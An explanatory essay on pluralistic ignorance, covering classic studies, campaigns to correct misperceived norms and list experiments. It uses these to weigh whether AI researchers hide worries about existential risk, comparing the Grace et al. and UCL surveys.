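# Pluralistic ignorance and the claim that AI researchers hide their worries

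## What pluralistic ignorance is and how it arises

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately hold one view, mistakenly believe that most of the others hold another, and act on that belief. Social psychologists have used the idea since the 1930s to explain why racial segregation outlasted much of the support for it, why students sit silently through lectures they cannot follow, and why a crowd may watch an emergency without helping. The idea also underlies the claim that many AI researchers worry about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future) but stay quiet because they think their colleagues don't share that worry.

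Whether that claim is true depends on how worried researchers are, what they believe about each other, and whether that belief keeps them quiet. A researcher's own view of the risk is a first-order belief, and their view of what colleagues think about it is a second-order belief. The perception gap is the actual share of people who hold a view minus the group's average estimate of that share. If 60 of the 100 people in a laboratory consider existential risk from AI a serious concern, and all 100 guess how many do, with an average guess of 36, the gap is 60 − 36 = 24 percentage points. A gap near zero means that the average guess is accurate, even if individual guesses are far off. A negative gap means that people, on average, overestimate how many of their colleagues are worried.

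Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, points out that one person alone cannot be pluralistically ignorant, because the term describes an error that group members share and that runs in one direction. The group is confident in its error rather than uncertain. Philosophers have tried to define the term more strictly. *The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance* starts from Bjerring and colleagues' (2014) definition, in which every member believes some proposition, thinks everyone else believes the opposite, acts as if the opposite were true, and treats the others' behaviour as strong evidence of what they think. The paper adds that people act against their belief because they see a social cost in acting on it. Hardly any real group is that unanimous, and survey researchers make do with the difference in averages.

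### Students, villagers and white Americans

In 1924 the American psychologist Floyd Allport published *Social Psychology*, which described an "impression of universality", a person's sense that everyone else in the group shares an attitude. Later writers often call it the illusion of universality. In Miller's account, Allport reasoned that social life requires people to know what their peers habitually feel and do, and that they have to infer this from limited and possibly misleading information. Allport and a student, Daniel Katz, introduced the term "pluralistic ignorance" in a 1931 book.

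Katz and Allport's data came from Syracuse University, which set aside two hours in 1926 for its students to fill in a long questionnaire. According to Rice, in *Review of Students' Attitudes by Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport*, some 3,510 students answered it, anonymously. In the usual account of the results, which Miller repeats, most white fraternity members had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities but consistently voted to exclude them because they believed they were outnumbered.

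The founding example, Katz and Allport's *Students' Attitudes*, is weaker evidence of pluralistic ignorance than its retellings suggest. Its closing summary reports that no more than 5 per cent of students would admit Black students to intimate social relationships. Students who excluded others often attributed this to public opinion or their house's reputation rather than to their own feelings. Katz and Allport suspected that this might be a rationalisation, in which a student projects a prejudice onto the group and the group's supposed agreement then strengthens the prejudice. "I wouldn't mind, but the others would" can be a true report or an excuse, and a questionnaire answer doesn't show which. In the foreword, Katz and Allport also refused to treat what a student tells a roommate as the real opinion and what the same student tells a professor as a fiction, since both affect how the student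 behaves.

Richard Schanck, another of Allport's students, got to know the people of a village in upstate New York well enough to hear their private views. According to Simply Psychology's *Pluralistic Ignorance*, many of them disapproved of strict, church-backed bans on card-playing and dancing, but obeyed them in public and assumed that their neighbours supported the bans. Richman (1973), in *A Study of Pluralistic Ignorance in the Context of the Women's Liberation Movement*, traces the error partly to a Mrs Salt, the minister's daughter, who shared her opinions so freely that other villagers took them for the village's.

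Segregation is the case with the largest stakes. Using survey data from the late 1960s, Hubert O'Gorman (1975) found that most white American adults substantially overestimated how many other white Americans supported it. Only a minority still favoured strict segregation, and people often overestimated the size of that minority by a factor of two or more. Racially intolerant people overestimated how many others agreed with them, while tolerant people underestimated how many shared their views. On the reading that Miller reports, many tolerant people then went along with arrangements they no longer supported. That last step is an inference. A survey taken at one moment cannot show how much longer segregation lasted because people misjudged each other.

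### Large groups: judging by the people in view

Nobody in a large group can watch everyone, so members judge the whole group from the part they can see, which is seldom a fair sample. The people who talk most, or speak for the group, tend to hold its distinctive values most strongly, but listeners assume they are typical. Even listeners who know the sample is skewed may correct for it too little, and anyone who keeps quiet because they misjudge the group skews it further. The sociologist Robert Merton therefore thought pluralistic ignorance was common in a group where "mutual observability of its members is slight".

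In a 1972 study, Charles Korte found pluralistic ignorance at Vassar College, which was then markedly liberal. Students gave their views on subjects such as drugs, sex, Vietnam and religion, then filled in the same questionnaire as they thought others on their course would. They overestimated how radical the others were. Korte attributed this to the most liberal students and teachers, a conspicuous minority whose side of each issue was the one people heard. Prisons show a similar pattern. Guards and inmates each thought their own group was more hostile to the other than it was, and Klofas and Toch (1982) found that the hardliners in both groups were the most likely to see themselves as spokesmen.

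Pluralistic ignorance can arise even when the most visible people are neither extreme nor insincere. Willower and Packard (1972) found that most of the schoolteachers they studied believed that most of their colleagues favoured strict control of pupils, but only a few favoured it themselves. Teachers feel pressure to present a united front to a class, and their colleagues mistook this for what they really believed. News coverage can also mislead a whole country about its own views. Isenberg and Brauer (2024) argue that if the media often report discrimination but rarely report how widely people support diversity, audiences will conclude that most Americans care little about diversity.

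This mechanism can produce errors in either direction. When Breed and Ktsanes (1961) asked a Protestant congregation and a sample of New Orleans residents about desegregation, people erred towards the older belief, thinking their neighbours more segregationist than they were. Korte's students erred the other way, towards the radical position. Richman suggests that the direction depends on how much people discuss the issue. When they rarely discuss it, each tends to claim to hold the culturally approved attitude more strongly than their peers do. When there is a lot of talk, even from a few people, listeners overestimate how common the view they hear is. Among AI researchers, the mechanism could therefore just as well produce the reverse of the error that the claim requires. If the most worried researchers are also the most vocal, their colleagues will overestimate how common worry is.

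### Small groups: reading calm into silence

The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley showed that groups misjudge how worried their members are even when everyone can see everyone else, which a skewed sample cannot explain. When something ambiguous happens, each bystander is alarmed but doesn't want to look foolish by overreacting, so they keep a calm face while checking how the others are reacting. Because the others are doing the same, each person sees calm faces, concludes that nobody else is worried, and does nothing.

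In Latané and Darley's 1968 smoke-room experiment, participants filled in questionnaires alone or in groups of three while artificial smoke came in through a wall vent. According to Simply Psychology, 75 per cent of those who sat alone reported the smoke. After six minutes, when nobody could read the questionnaires any longer, at least one person had reported it in 38 per cent of the groups. If three people each had a 75 per cent chance of reporting and acted independently, at least one would report about 98 per cent of the time (1 − 0.25³).

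The experiment measured reporting, while the evidence that people misread each other comes from interviews, which showed that group members had been reluctant to look anxious and had watched one another for signs of alarm. Group size can also hold people back through diffusion of responsibility, in which a person who does recognise an emergency leaves it to somebody else.

In 1987, Dale Miller and Cathy McFarland studied the misreading itself. Their model was the silent classroom, which they describe in a later chapter, *When Social Comparison Goes Awry* (Miller and McFarland, 2024). A lecturer stops for questions, the bewildered students glance furtively at each other, and no one raises a hand. The puzzle is why each student, who stays silent to avoid embarrassment, takes the others' silence for understanding.

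Miller and McFarland first had people rate themselves and the average person on a series of traits. People rated themselves higher on the traits that make a person socially inhibited. Miller and McFarland then gave participants a confusing assignment and the chance to ask the experimenter about it, which might help but might also embarrass them. Participants avoided asking, yet overestimated the percentage of others who would ask. Finally, Miller and McFarland put whole groups in the same situation. Confused participants who admitted that fear of embarrassment had kept them from asking thought the others hadn't asked because they weren't confused.

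Miller sees two routes to that conclusion. People may fail to notice how alike everyone's behaviour is, because they know their own feelings but see only other people's faces, and they overestimate how much their own feelings show. Gilovich and colleagues (1998) demonstrated this "illusion of transparency" with people who tried to hide their disgust at a drink and did so better than they thought. Alternatively, people may notice that everyone is behaving alike but explain it differently, attributing their own silence to nerves and other people's to comprehension. The illusion of transparency can also affect people who do speak up, but only mildly. Someone who objects gently to a sexist joke, to register disapproval without making a scene, tends to think the objection came across more clearly than it did. A researcher who makes a hedged remark about risk in a meeting could make the same mistake.

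The large-group and small-group errors can reinforce each other. A loud minority may first give people the wrong impression of what others think. Once people hide their own views in response, even a fair sample of colleagues will mislead them, because those colleagues are hiding their views too.

### False consensus, falsified preferences and other neighbours

The false consensus effect is the tendency of people who hold a view to estimate its support higher than people who do not hold it. Allport had described the underlying habit as "social projection" by 1940, in *Polls and the Science of Public Opinion*. False consensus can occur alongside pluralistic ignorance, although Simply Psychology calls it the mirror image. False consensus is a correlation between people's own views and their estimates, whereas pluralistic ignorance is a difference between the average estimate and the truth. In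 the laboratory of 100, suppose that the 60 worried people guess on average that 40 are worried, and the 40 unworried people guess 30. The worried guess higher, which is false consensus. The overall average is still 36 (0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 30), far below the true 60, so there is also pluralistic ignorance. O'Gorman's white Americans showed both, as did the Australians in a climate survey that Geiger and colleagues describe. The Australians mistook majority or near-majority beliefs in climate change for minority ones, and the sceptics especially overestimated how many people denied it altogether.

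Some projection is reasonable, since a person's own opinion is one piece of evidence about what people think, but people project too much. In *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, Krueger and Clement (1994) found this bias even in participants who had been taught about it or given feedback on actual agreement.

Preference falsification is the economist Timur Kuran's term for misstating one's preferences in public because of perceived social pressure. It is an act, whereas pluralistic ignorance is a state of belief, and it involves expressing a false view rather than just keeping quiet. Preference falsification often causes pluralistic ignorance but can also occur without it. For example, citizens of a police state may know that their neighbours also hate the government and still cheer at the parade.

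Kuran's theory also explains why silence can end abruptly. People differ in how many others must speak before they will, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter had already worked out for crowds. In a group of ten, one person might speak unprompted, another after one person has spoken, another after two have, and so on up to nine. All ten end up speaking. If the person who was waiting for one speaker waits for two instead, the first person speaks and nobody follows. Private opinion is the same in both groups, so an observer who knew what everybody thought could still not predict which group would stay silent.

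The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann published her theory of the spiral of silence in 1974. It holds that people who feel outnumbered speak less because they fear isolation, which makes their view look even rarer and silences more of them. If they are wrong about being outnumbered, pluralistic ignorance starts the spiral, but they may be right. Noelle-Neumann did not think such a spiral could last indefinitely in a society.

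People sometimes comply with a norm they dislike and also punish others who break it. Under communism in Eastern Europe, citizens who wanted to prove their loyalty joined in vilifying dissidents whose positions they privately admired. Psychologists call this false enforcement, which the podcast You Are Not So Smart covers in its 2020 episode *The psychology behind why people defend the norms they secretly despise*. Damon Centola, Robb Willer and Michael Macy built a computer model of the process in 2005. In it, a few true believers could trigger widespread enforcement by simulated people who privately rejected the norm, provided that each of them saw only their near neighbours. False enforcement is harder to see through than silence because criticising someone for breaking a norm looks like much stronger evidence of conviction than saying nothing.

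All these situations lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In Hans Christian Andersen's story of the emperor's new clothes, every onlooker can see that the emperor is naked before the child shouts it. After the shout, each onlooker also knows that the others have heard it. Correcting a misperception privately doesn't create common knowledge. If each member of the laboratory learns from a private note that 60 of the 100 are worried, the perception gap closes. But each may still suppose that the others got no such note, and so expect them to treat a worried colleague as an oddity. Reading the number out at a meeting removes that doubt as well.

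### Three explanations of silence

An observer can't tell from silence alone why a researcher is quiet. One possible explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which worried researchers underestimate how many colleagues are also worried and stay quiet for fear of looking foolish or alone. If this explanation is right, there should be a positive perception gap, and the silent researchers should be among those who guess too low. Correct information should also make them more willing to speak, especially if everyone receives it together.

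Silence can also come from known penalties. A researcher who expects to lose a job, money or a promotion for speaking out may still judge colleagues' opinions correctly. Removing the penalty or protecting the researcher from it should then make them much more willing to speak, while telling them that most colleagues agree should have little effect. In a thought experiment from *The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance*, a dictator known for his cruelty to advisers who disagree with him proposes a bad policy to thirty of them, and all thirty praise it. An adviser who concludes from this that the others like the policy is reasoning badly, because they would have praised it in any case. In general, the better people know the penalty, the less they should infer from each other's silence, and the harder it is to be honestly mistaken about what colleagues think.

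Researchers may also have no hidden concern. Some say little about existential risk because they think it is remote or badly posed, or have never given it much thought. If this fully explains their silence, their anonymous answers will match their public ones, and neither information nor protection will lead them to express more worry.

Misjudgement and fear are likely to occur together, which complicates the test. Miller gives the example of white American parents in the 1950s who learn that most other white parents would, like them, let their children play with Black children. They might still not allow it if they thought even a minority of the neighbours would object, since one hostile neighbour is unpleasant enough. Similarly, a researcher might misjudge colleagues and also fear an employer. Correcting the misjudgement would not remove the fear, and the researcher would stay silent. An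 information campaign that failed to get people talking would therefore not prove that they had judged each other correctly.

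## Experiments and campaigns that tell people what others think

If people go along with a norm because they misjudge what their peers think, correcting them should change what they do. Researchers have tested this most often on student drinking, with mixed results. Experiments on women's employment, immigration and climate change have had clearer effects, although the information may sometimes have changed people's own views as well as letting them act on views they already held.

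### Princeton students and alcohol

The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller described four studies of Princeton University students in their 1993 paper *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus*. In the first, 132 undergraduates rated, from 1 to 11, how comfortable they were with students' drinking habits and how comfortable they thought the average student was. Their own ratings averaged 5.33, but they put the average student at 7.04. Women saw a bigger difference between themselves and the average student (4.68 against 7.07) than men did (6.03 against 7.00). Students also overestimated how much their peers agreed with each other.

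In the second study, Prentice and Miller asked 242 students about their friends as well as the average student. They varied whether students rated themselves or other people first, to check that the order of the questions wasn't producing the gap (Liu, Shang and colleagues, *HumanStudy-Bench*, 2026). Students still rated themselves as less comfortable than both the average student and their friends. They saw their friends' behaviour up close, so a lack of contact can't fully explain the gap.

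For the third study, Prentice and Miller interviewed 50 second-year students at the start and end of a semester. The men's attitudes moved towards what they wrongly took to be the norm, while the women's did not. If the men really did become more comfortable with drinking, their mistaken belief about the norm was becoming true. Miller notes that pluralistic ignorance would then be hard to detect, because a later survey would show that people's private views matched their estimates of what others thought.

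The fourth study was about a political question, Princeton's ban on beer kegs. The 94 students overestimated how far their own views were from the campus norm. Those who felt most out of step were less willing to take action over the ban and felt more alienated from the university, expecting, for instance, to attend fewer reunions. People make a similar claim about AI researchers, that believing they are alone in their worries keeps them from acting. But the finding is a correlation, and students who already felt detached from Princeton may have been more likely to think they disagreed with everyone else.

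*Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) reports an experiment based on the finding. In their first week of classes, 452 new Princeton students watched a seven-minute video of social scenes involving alcohol, then joined a 20-minute discussion led by an older student. In half of the sessions, the leader described the gap between students' own comfort with drinking and their estimates of other students' comfort, and asked how such a mistake might arise. The other sessions were about making responsible individual decisions.

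Four to six months later, 143 of the students answered a questionnaire that did not mention the discussions. Those who had learned about pluralistic ignorance reported having 3.10 drinks a week, compared with 5.05 for the others. About a fifth of each group didn't drink at all, so the difference came from how much the drinkers drank.

Schroeder and Prentice tested two explanations for the difference. The discussion might have convinced students that their peers approved of less drinking than they had thought, or it might have weakened the pressure to follow the norm. Estimates of the average student's comfort fell over the semester, from 7.76 to 7.31, but by about the same amount in both groups, so the change in these estimates could not explain why one group drank less. Schroeder and Prentice concluded that the discussion had weakened the pressure.

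They based this on a scale that measures how much people fear others' disapproval. Among students who had discussed individual decisions, those with little fear of disapproval drank less when they thought the average student was more comfortable with drinking than they were, and the larger they thought this difference was, the less they drank. Fearful students drank more than average regardless of how comfortable they thought others were. Among students who had instead discussed pluralistic ignorance, the fearful ones showed the same pattern as everyone else.

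The trial is encouraging, but the difference only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .05). Schroeder and Prentice also assigned whole residential groups to a discussion but analysed the students as independent cases. People who live together tend to drink together, so this analysis probably overstates the strength of the evidence. University officials objected to leaving some students without any discussion, so the trial had no untreated group to rule out the possibility that talking about individual decisions made students drink more.

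### Posters for a whole campus

By then other researchers were trying to correct the same mistake on a much larger scale. In 1986 the sociologist Wesley Perkins and the psychologist Alan Berkowitz had asked students which of five statements about drinking best fitted their own attitude and which best fitted the campus's. Almost two thirds chose a moderate statement for themselves, that an occasional "drunk" is fine if it doesn't interfere with grades or responsibilities. Fewer than 20 per cent chose either of the two more permissive statements for themselves, but over 60 per cent thought one of them described the campus.

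According to The Dartmouth's *An accidental creation, social norms grows in influence* (2002), Perkins and Berkowitz wanted to apply the finding, and an alcohol educator at Northern Illinois University was the first to try. The method, known as social norms marketing, uses posters and fliers to tell students that most of their peers drink moderately. The Los Angeles Times' *Study Casts Doubt on Popular Strategy to Curb Campus Drinking* reported that by 2003 nearly half of four-year US colleges used some version of it, and alcohol manufacturers and government agencies had spent more than $8 million subsidizing it.

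The posters usually correct students' beliefs about how much others drink, while the mistake Prentice and Miller found at Princeton was about how others feel about drinking. A student could learn that most people have three drinks at a party and still believe that those people would happily have six.

In the first national evaluation, Henry Wechsler of the Harvard School of Public Health and his colleagues compared 37 colleges that ran campaigns with 61 that did not, using surveys from 1997, 1999 and 2001. Drinking did not fall at the campaign colleges on any of seven measures, and on some it rose. But the colleges chose whether to run a campaign, and those with a growing alcohol problem had more reason to do so.

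William DeJong's trials avoided that difficulty by assigning colleges at random. The first, *A Multisite Randomized Trial of Social Norms Marketing Campaigns* (DeJong, Schneider and colleagues, 2006), studied 18 institutions and found that students at the campaign colleges had a lower relative risk of alcohol consumption. A second trial with nearly the same title, *A multisite randomized trial of social norms marketing campaigns*, failed to replicate this. After three years, students at the campaign colleges neither drank significantly less nor thought that their peers did. Because the campaign didn't correct the misperception, the second trial can't show whether correcting it would change how much students drink.

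Posters can fail to change perceptions for practical reasons, such as who sees them and whether people believe them. In *An exploratory cluster randomised trial*, Moore, Williams and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 50 Welsh residence halls to a campaign or to no campaign. In the campaign halls, 80 per cent of students saw the posters, but so did 43 per cent in the other halls. Little more than half of the students found the messages credible. These figures are rough because only 15 per cent of the students answered the survey.

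*Process and outcome evaluation of a social norms approach intervention* (2024) compared students in Antwerp, where a campaign ran, with students in Ghent, where there was none. It reports that the Antwerp students' misperceptions of their peers' drinking shrank, most of all among women and among students who had seen the campaign, but that their own drinking did not change significantly. In Schroeder and Prentice's study, by contrast, students drank less but ended up no better informed than the comparison group.

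The broadest assessment is *Social norms information for alcohol misuse in university and college students* (Foxcroft, Moreira and colleagues, 2015), a review for Cochrane, which pools the results of health trials. Most of the trials gave students personal feedback comparing their drinking with other students', either online, by post or face to face. Four or more months later, the information had reduced binge drinking by 0.06 of a standard deviation and the quantity students drank by 0.08. For the Princeton students who discussed individual decisions, 0.08 of a standard deviation would be about half a drink a week, compared with the two-drink difference Schroeder and Prentice found. Foxcroft and colleagues judged the effects too small to matter for policy and could not rule out bias as a cause.

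Supporters of the method objected that the review was mostly not about marketing campaigns. The National Social Norms Center's *New Meta-Analysis of Social Norms Interventions* (2015), responding to an earlier version of the review, pointed out that it included only three studies of such campaigns. This is a fair objection to using the review to dismiss posters, but it does little to support them, since the best direct evidence is still two randomised trials with conflicting results.

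### Saudi husbands, American donors and the climate

The clearest success was an experiment in Saudi Arabia, where husbands had the final say on whether their wives could work. In *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott report recruiting 500 young married men in Riyadh and bringing them together in groups of about 30 from the same area. In private, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man also guessed how many others in his session had agreed, with a reward for accuracy, and about three quarters guessed too low.

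Half of the men, chosen at random, then learned the true figure for their session. Finally, every man chose between a gift card and signing his wife up to a job-matching service. Of the men who had learned the figure, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of those who had not. Choosing the service meant giving up the gift card, so the choice was more than a polite answer to a survey question.

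Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men again. About 16 per cent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the other men's wives. About 6 per cent had been to an interview, compared with about 1 per cent. The share working outside the home was not significantly higher, which is unsurprising after only a few months and because husbands could not control employers' decisions. In a separate experiment, women who learned how many men supported women working outside the home were more likely to choose a better-paid temporary job outside the home over a version they could do at home.

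The Saudi men received a precise figure about a small group of men like themselves, and almost immediately faced a decision to which it was relevant. A student who walks past a poster reads a general claim about thousands of strangers and may not decide whether to drink until days later. The men could also sign up by choosing an option on a form, without confronting anyone.

Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin looked more directly at speech in *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020). Shortly before the 2016 US presidential election, they asked people in eight safely Republican states whether to authorise a donation to an anti-immigration organisation. Some participants answered in complete privacy, while others knew that a researcher might contact them about their answer. In the private group, 54 per cent authorised the donation, compared with 34 per cent in the other group. This gap almost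 disappeared among participants who had first read that Donald Trump was certain to win their state.

This design separates what people want to do from what they will do when others might know, which is the comparison needed to test the claim about AI researchers. The results also show that learning what others think can make people more willing to express intolerance, just as it can make a husband more willing to support his wife's career. In a second experiment, people treated someone who had publicly expressed a xenophobic view less harshly if the view was popular where that person lived. Publicizing a view's popularity can therefore reduce the actual penalty for voicing it, as well as correct exaggerated beliefs about that penalty.

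People around the world appear to underestimate others' support for climate action. Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries for *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (2024). Of those surveyed, 69 per cent said they were willing to contribute 1 per cent of their income each month to fighting global warming. The average estimate of that share was 43 per cent, a gap of 26 percentage points. Respondents did not have to pay anything to say yes, so the true share may be lower and the gap smaller.

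The same four economists tested a correction in the United States. They told some participants how many Americans try to fight climate change, or how many think people should, and then asked everyone to divide a sum of money between themselves and a climate charity. The information increased both donations and support for climate policies. The effects were largest among people who doubted that climate change was real or dangerous.

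That last result is hard to explain by hidden concern alone. If the information only freed people to act on worries they already had, it should have affected the worried most. Sceptics who gave more may have wanted to fit in, or may have taken other people's concern as evidence that there was something to worry about. Similarly, AI researchers who express more worry after seeing a poll of their colleagues might have been hiding it before, or the poll might have persuaded them. Distinguishing the two would require a record of what each researcher privately thought before seeing the poll.

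YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, ran a version of these experiments on groups of 20 language-model agents. YS gave sixteen agents in each group a "private belief" against some policy by writing it into their prompts, along with a goal of fitting in. Depending on the model, 64 to 94 per cent of these agents conformed in the group discussion, counting neutral statements as conformity. The rates were still 52 to 92 per cent without the goal or a description of what others supposedly thought. When one agent announced that 80 per cent of the group privately disagreed, open opposition usually failed to spread. The results show how models play an assigned role, and are weak evidence about people.

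### When a correction changes behaviour

People first have to believe the correction. Miller points out that to accept a surprising figure about their peers, people must overrule what they have seen for themselves, and that even when they accept it, they rarely move their estimates all the way to the true number. He thinks they accept it more easily if someone also explains how they were misled. Schroeder and Prentice's discussion leaders did this, but it is hard to do on a poster.

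A correction also works only if the misperception is what is holding people back. In Australia, Michael Wenzel found that taxpayers underestimated how strongly others believed in claiming deductions honestly. Taxpayers who learned the truth later claimed less than those who did not, according to their tax records. Miller's explanation is that honest taxpayers feel like suckers when they think everybody else is cheating, and the correction removes that feeling.

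Correcting people's beliefs about their peers can leave other obstacles in place. Men in a study by Lucy De Souza and Toni Schmader underestimated how much other men approved of standing up for women who face sexism. Correcting them was not enough to get them to step in when they saw sexism, although they seemed far more comfortable stepping in after watching someone else do it. In another experiment, Robert Chernoff and Gerald Davison corrected students' beliefs about how many of their peers took sexual risks. Over the next six months, women reported fewer partners and men reported using condoms more, but neither group reported talking more with their partners about safe sex, even though the students had also set that goal.

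Telling colleagues about a fear of AI is more like having that conversation than like using a condom or filling in a tax return, so researchers who learned from a survey that most of their colleagues were worried might still wait for a colleague to bring it up first.

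## Surveys of hidden opinion, and what they show about AI researchers

To detect pluralistic ignorance in a group, researchers have to ask its members what they think, in conditions where they can answer honestly, and how many other members they believe agree with them. Both questions must be about the same statement and the same group. Most pollsters ask only the first question, and so do most people who have surveyed AI researchers about existential risk.

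### Private answers and the list experiment

Todd Rose, a former Harvard professor, brought the subject to a general audience in *Collective Illusions* (2022). In 2019 his think tank, Populace, and the polling company Gallup had surveyed Americans on how they define success. About 97 per cent said that a successful person follows their own interests and talents to become the best they can be at what they care about most, but 92 per cent thought that others would define success as being rich, famous or prominent in a career.

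That survey did ask people about each other, but the gap may be smaller than it looks. Few people like to admit that they want to be rich and famous, even to a pollster who promises confidentiality, so some of the 97 per cent may have given the respectable answer. "Other people" is also vague, so one respondent might picture the neighbours and another the people on television.

Populace's later surveys of "private opinion" compare people's answers to direct questions with what they reveal when nobody can trace the answer to them. The surveys use the list experiment, in which people report only how many statements on a list they agree with. For example, a pollster might give 500 people a list of four harmless statements, and another 500 the same list plus a sensitive one. The first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.4. If people were assigned to the lists at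 random, the extra 0.3 must come from the sensitive statement, so about 30 per cent of people agree with it.

In 2022, Populace reported that 59 per cent of Americans said masks were effective at stopping the spread of Covid when asked directly, but only 47 per cent agreed in a list experiment. Among Democrats, 44 per cent said openly that chief executives should take public stands on social issues, compared with 11 per cent in a list experiment. Other list experiments have found much smaller gaps. Timothy Frye and colleagues used the method in Russia in 2015 to check Vladimir Putin's approval ratings of well over 80 per cent, and still found support of about 80 per cent. Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor (2020) pooled three decades of list experiments and found that the results typically differed from direct answers by less than 10 percentage points.

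Differences of that size are hard to detect. If the number of statements people agree with has a standard deviation of 1, the 30 per cent in the example has a margin of error of about 12 points, compared with about 3 points if the pollster had asked all 1,000 people directly. Reducing the list's margin to 3 points would take about 17,000 people, several times as many as have answered any of the surveys of AI researchers described below. The method also fails to protect anyone who agrees with every statement, since a count of five out of five reveals all their answers.

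A list experiment also doesn't measure what people think others believe. The Democrats who privately didn't want chief executives to speak out may have known that other Democrats felt the same. A difference between direct and list answers is evidence of preference falsification, but showing pluralistic ignorance requires a second question about what respondents think others believe.

### Wrong guesses without social pressure

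People can misjudge a group even if everyone in it speaks freely. Someone who isn't sure how common a view is will tend to hedge by guessing closer to 50 per cent. Suppose that 80 per cent of a group openly hold a view, and its members have an accurate impression of that share but give it a weight of only 0.6, with the remaining 0.4 on an even split. They will estimate the share at 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68 per cent, a perception gap of 12 points.

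*Bias and Ignorance in Demographic Perception* (David Landy, Brian Guay and Tyler Marghetis, 2018) showed that this kind of hedging accounts for much of the error in people's estimates of the size of groups such as immigrants. People overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones. This pattern looks like prejudice or misinformation, but it also appears when people estimate quantities with no political meaning.

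People who hedge their guesses towards 50 per cent will underestimate a majority, but they will still guess that it is a majority. Such hedging therefore can't fully explain the global climate survey, in which the average guess put a clear majority below 50 per cent. Hedging towards a lower number could still produce that kind of result. If people assume that most opinions have about 30 per cent support, and give that assumption 40 per cent of the weight in their guess, they will put a true majority of 60 per cent at 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 30 = 48 per cent.

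Hedging instead makes people overestimate how common rare views are. If 3 per cent of a group hold a view, members who hedge as before will guess about 22 per cent. So if serious worry about existential risk is uncommon among AI researchers, they would probably overestimate how common it is, even if no one were especially outspoken or quiet.

Rachel Sargent and Leonard Newman (2021) reviewed how psychologists study pluralistic ignorance and found a wide variety of methods, which makes results hard to compare. Choosing which group to survey is a particular problem for AI. "AI researchers" could mean the staff of a few leading companies, everyone who publishes at the main conferences, or the much larger number who apply machine learning to medicine or engineering. If an employee of a leading company says that most AI researchers are worried, that may be true only of their colleagues.

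### How worried are AI researchers?

The best-known figure comes from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, all of whom had published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. They asked about extinction in three ways and assigned the versions at random. In the simplest version, respondents estimated how likely AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered that version, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

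*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. In June and July 2024, O'Donovan's team at University College London asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", as part of a longer survey. Of the 4,260 people in the final sample, 3,718 wrote something. The team sorted the answers by hand, and only 3.4 per cent fell under existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

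Both results can be true. Suppose 100 researchers all think there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will cause extinction or something like it. If three of them name this as their greatest worry and the other 97 name something they consider more likely or closer, such as a flood of false information before the next election, the group would reproduce both headline figures without anyone hiding or misreporting their views. Grace's team asked how likely an outcome was, so even people who rarely think about it had to give a number. O'Donovan's team let each respondent name only one worry, so the survey did not record their second-greatest.

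The 3 per cent figure also depends on how the coders defined their categories. They counted worries about alignment and control separately (4.0 per cent), along with human disempowerment (1.0 per cent), which Grace's team had included in the extinction question. Together the three categories come to 8.4 per cent, or less if some answers fell into more than one. Karanam, who did most of the coding, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 per cent figure is incomplete because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. In a separate question, though, 87 per cent of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and only 9 per cent thought the risks were greater.

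Karanam also found that the share of respondents naming existential risk was about the same in universities and in industry. This is slight evidence against the idea that company staff are privately much more alarmed than academics. It can't show whether either group says less in public than it wrote on the form.

Each side has criticised the other's survey. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and leaves no room for people who see the risks differently. Some of the researchers Grace's team invited made similar complaints in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part, partly because some required respondents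 to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.

Grace replies in an *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which runs the survey. Grace concedes that the answers are not reliable forecasts, but says they refute the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Grace also thinks the UCL survey was weaker. About 15 per cent of the researchers Grace's team contacted took part, compared with about 4 per cent in the UCL survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people they analysed were 4.3 per cent of the 99,516 they invited. They do not report checking whether the people who answered differed from those who didn't.

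Low response rates matter because worried people may be more likely to answer. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the survey only as being about the future of AI progress, and by paying participants. A more convincing check was to look at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5 per cent, so enthusiasts alone can't explain that figure. But people like Dietterich, who have thought about the question and reject it, may still have been less likely to respond.

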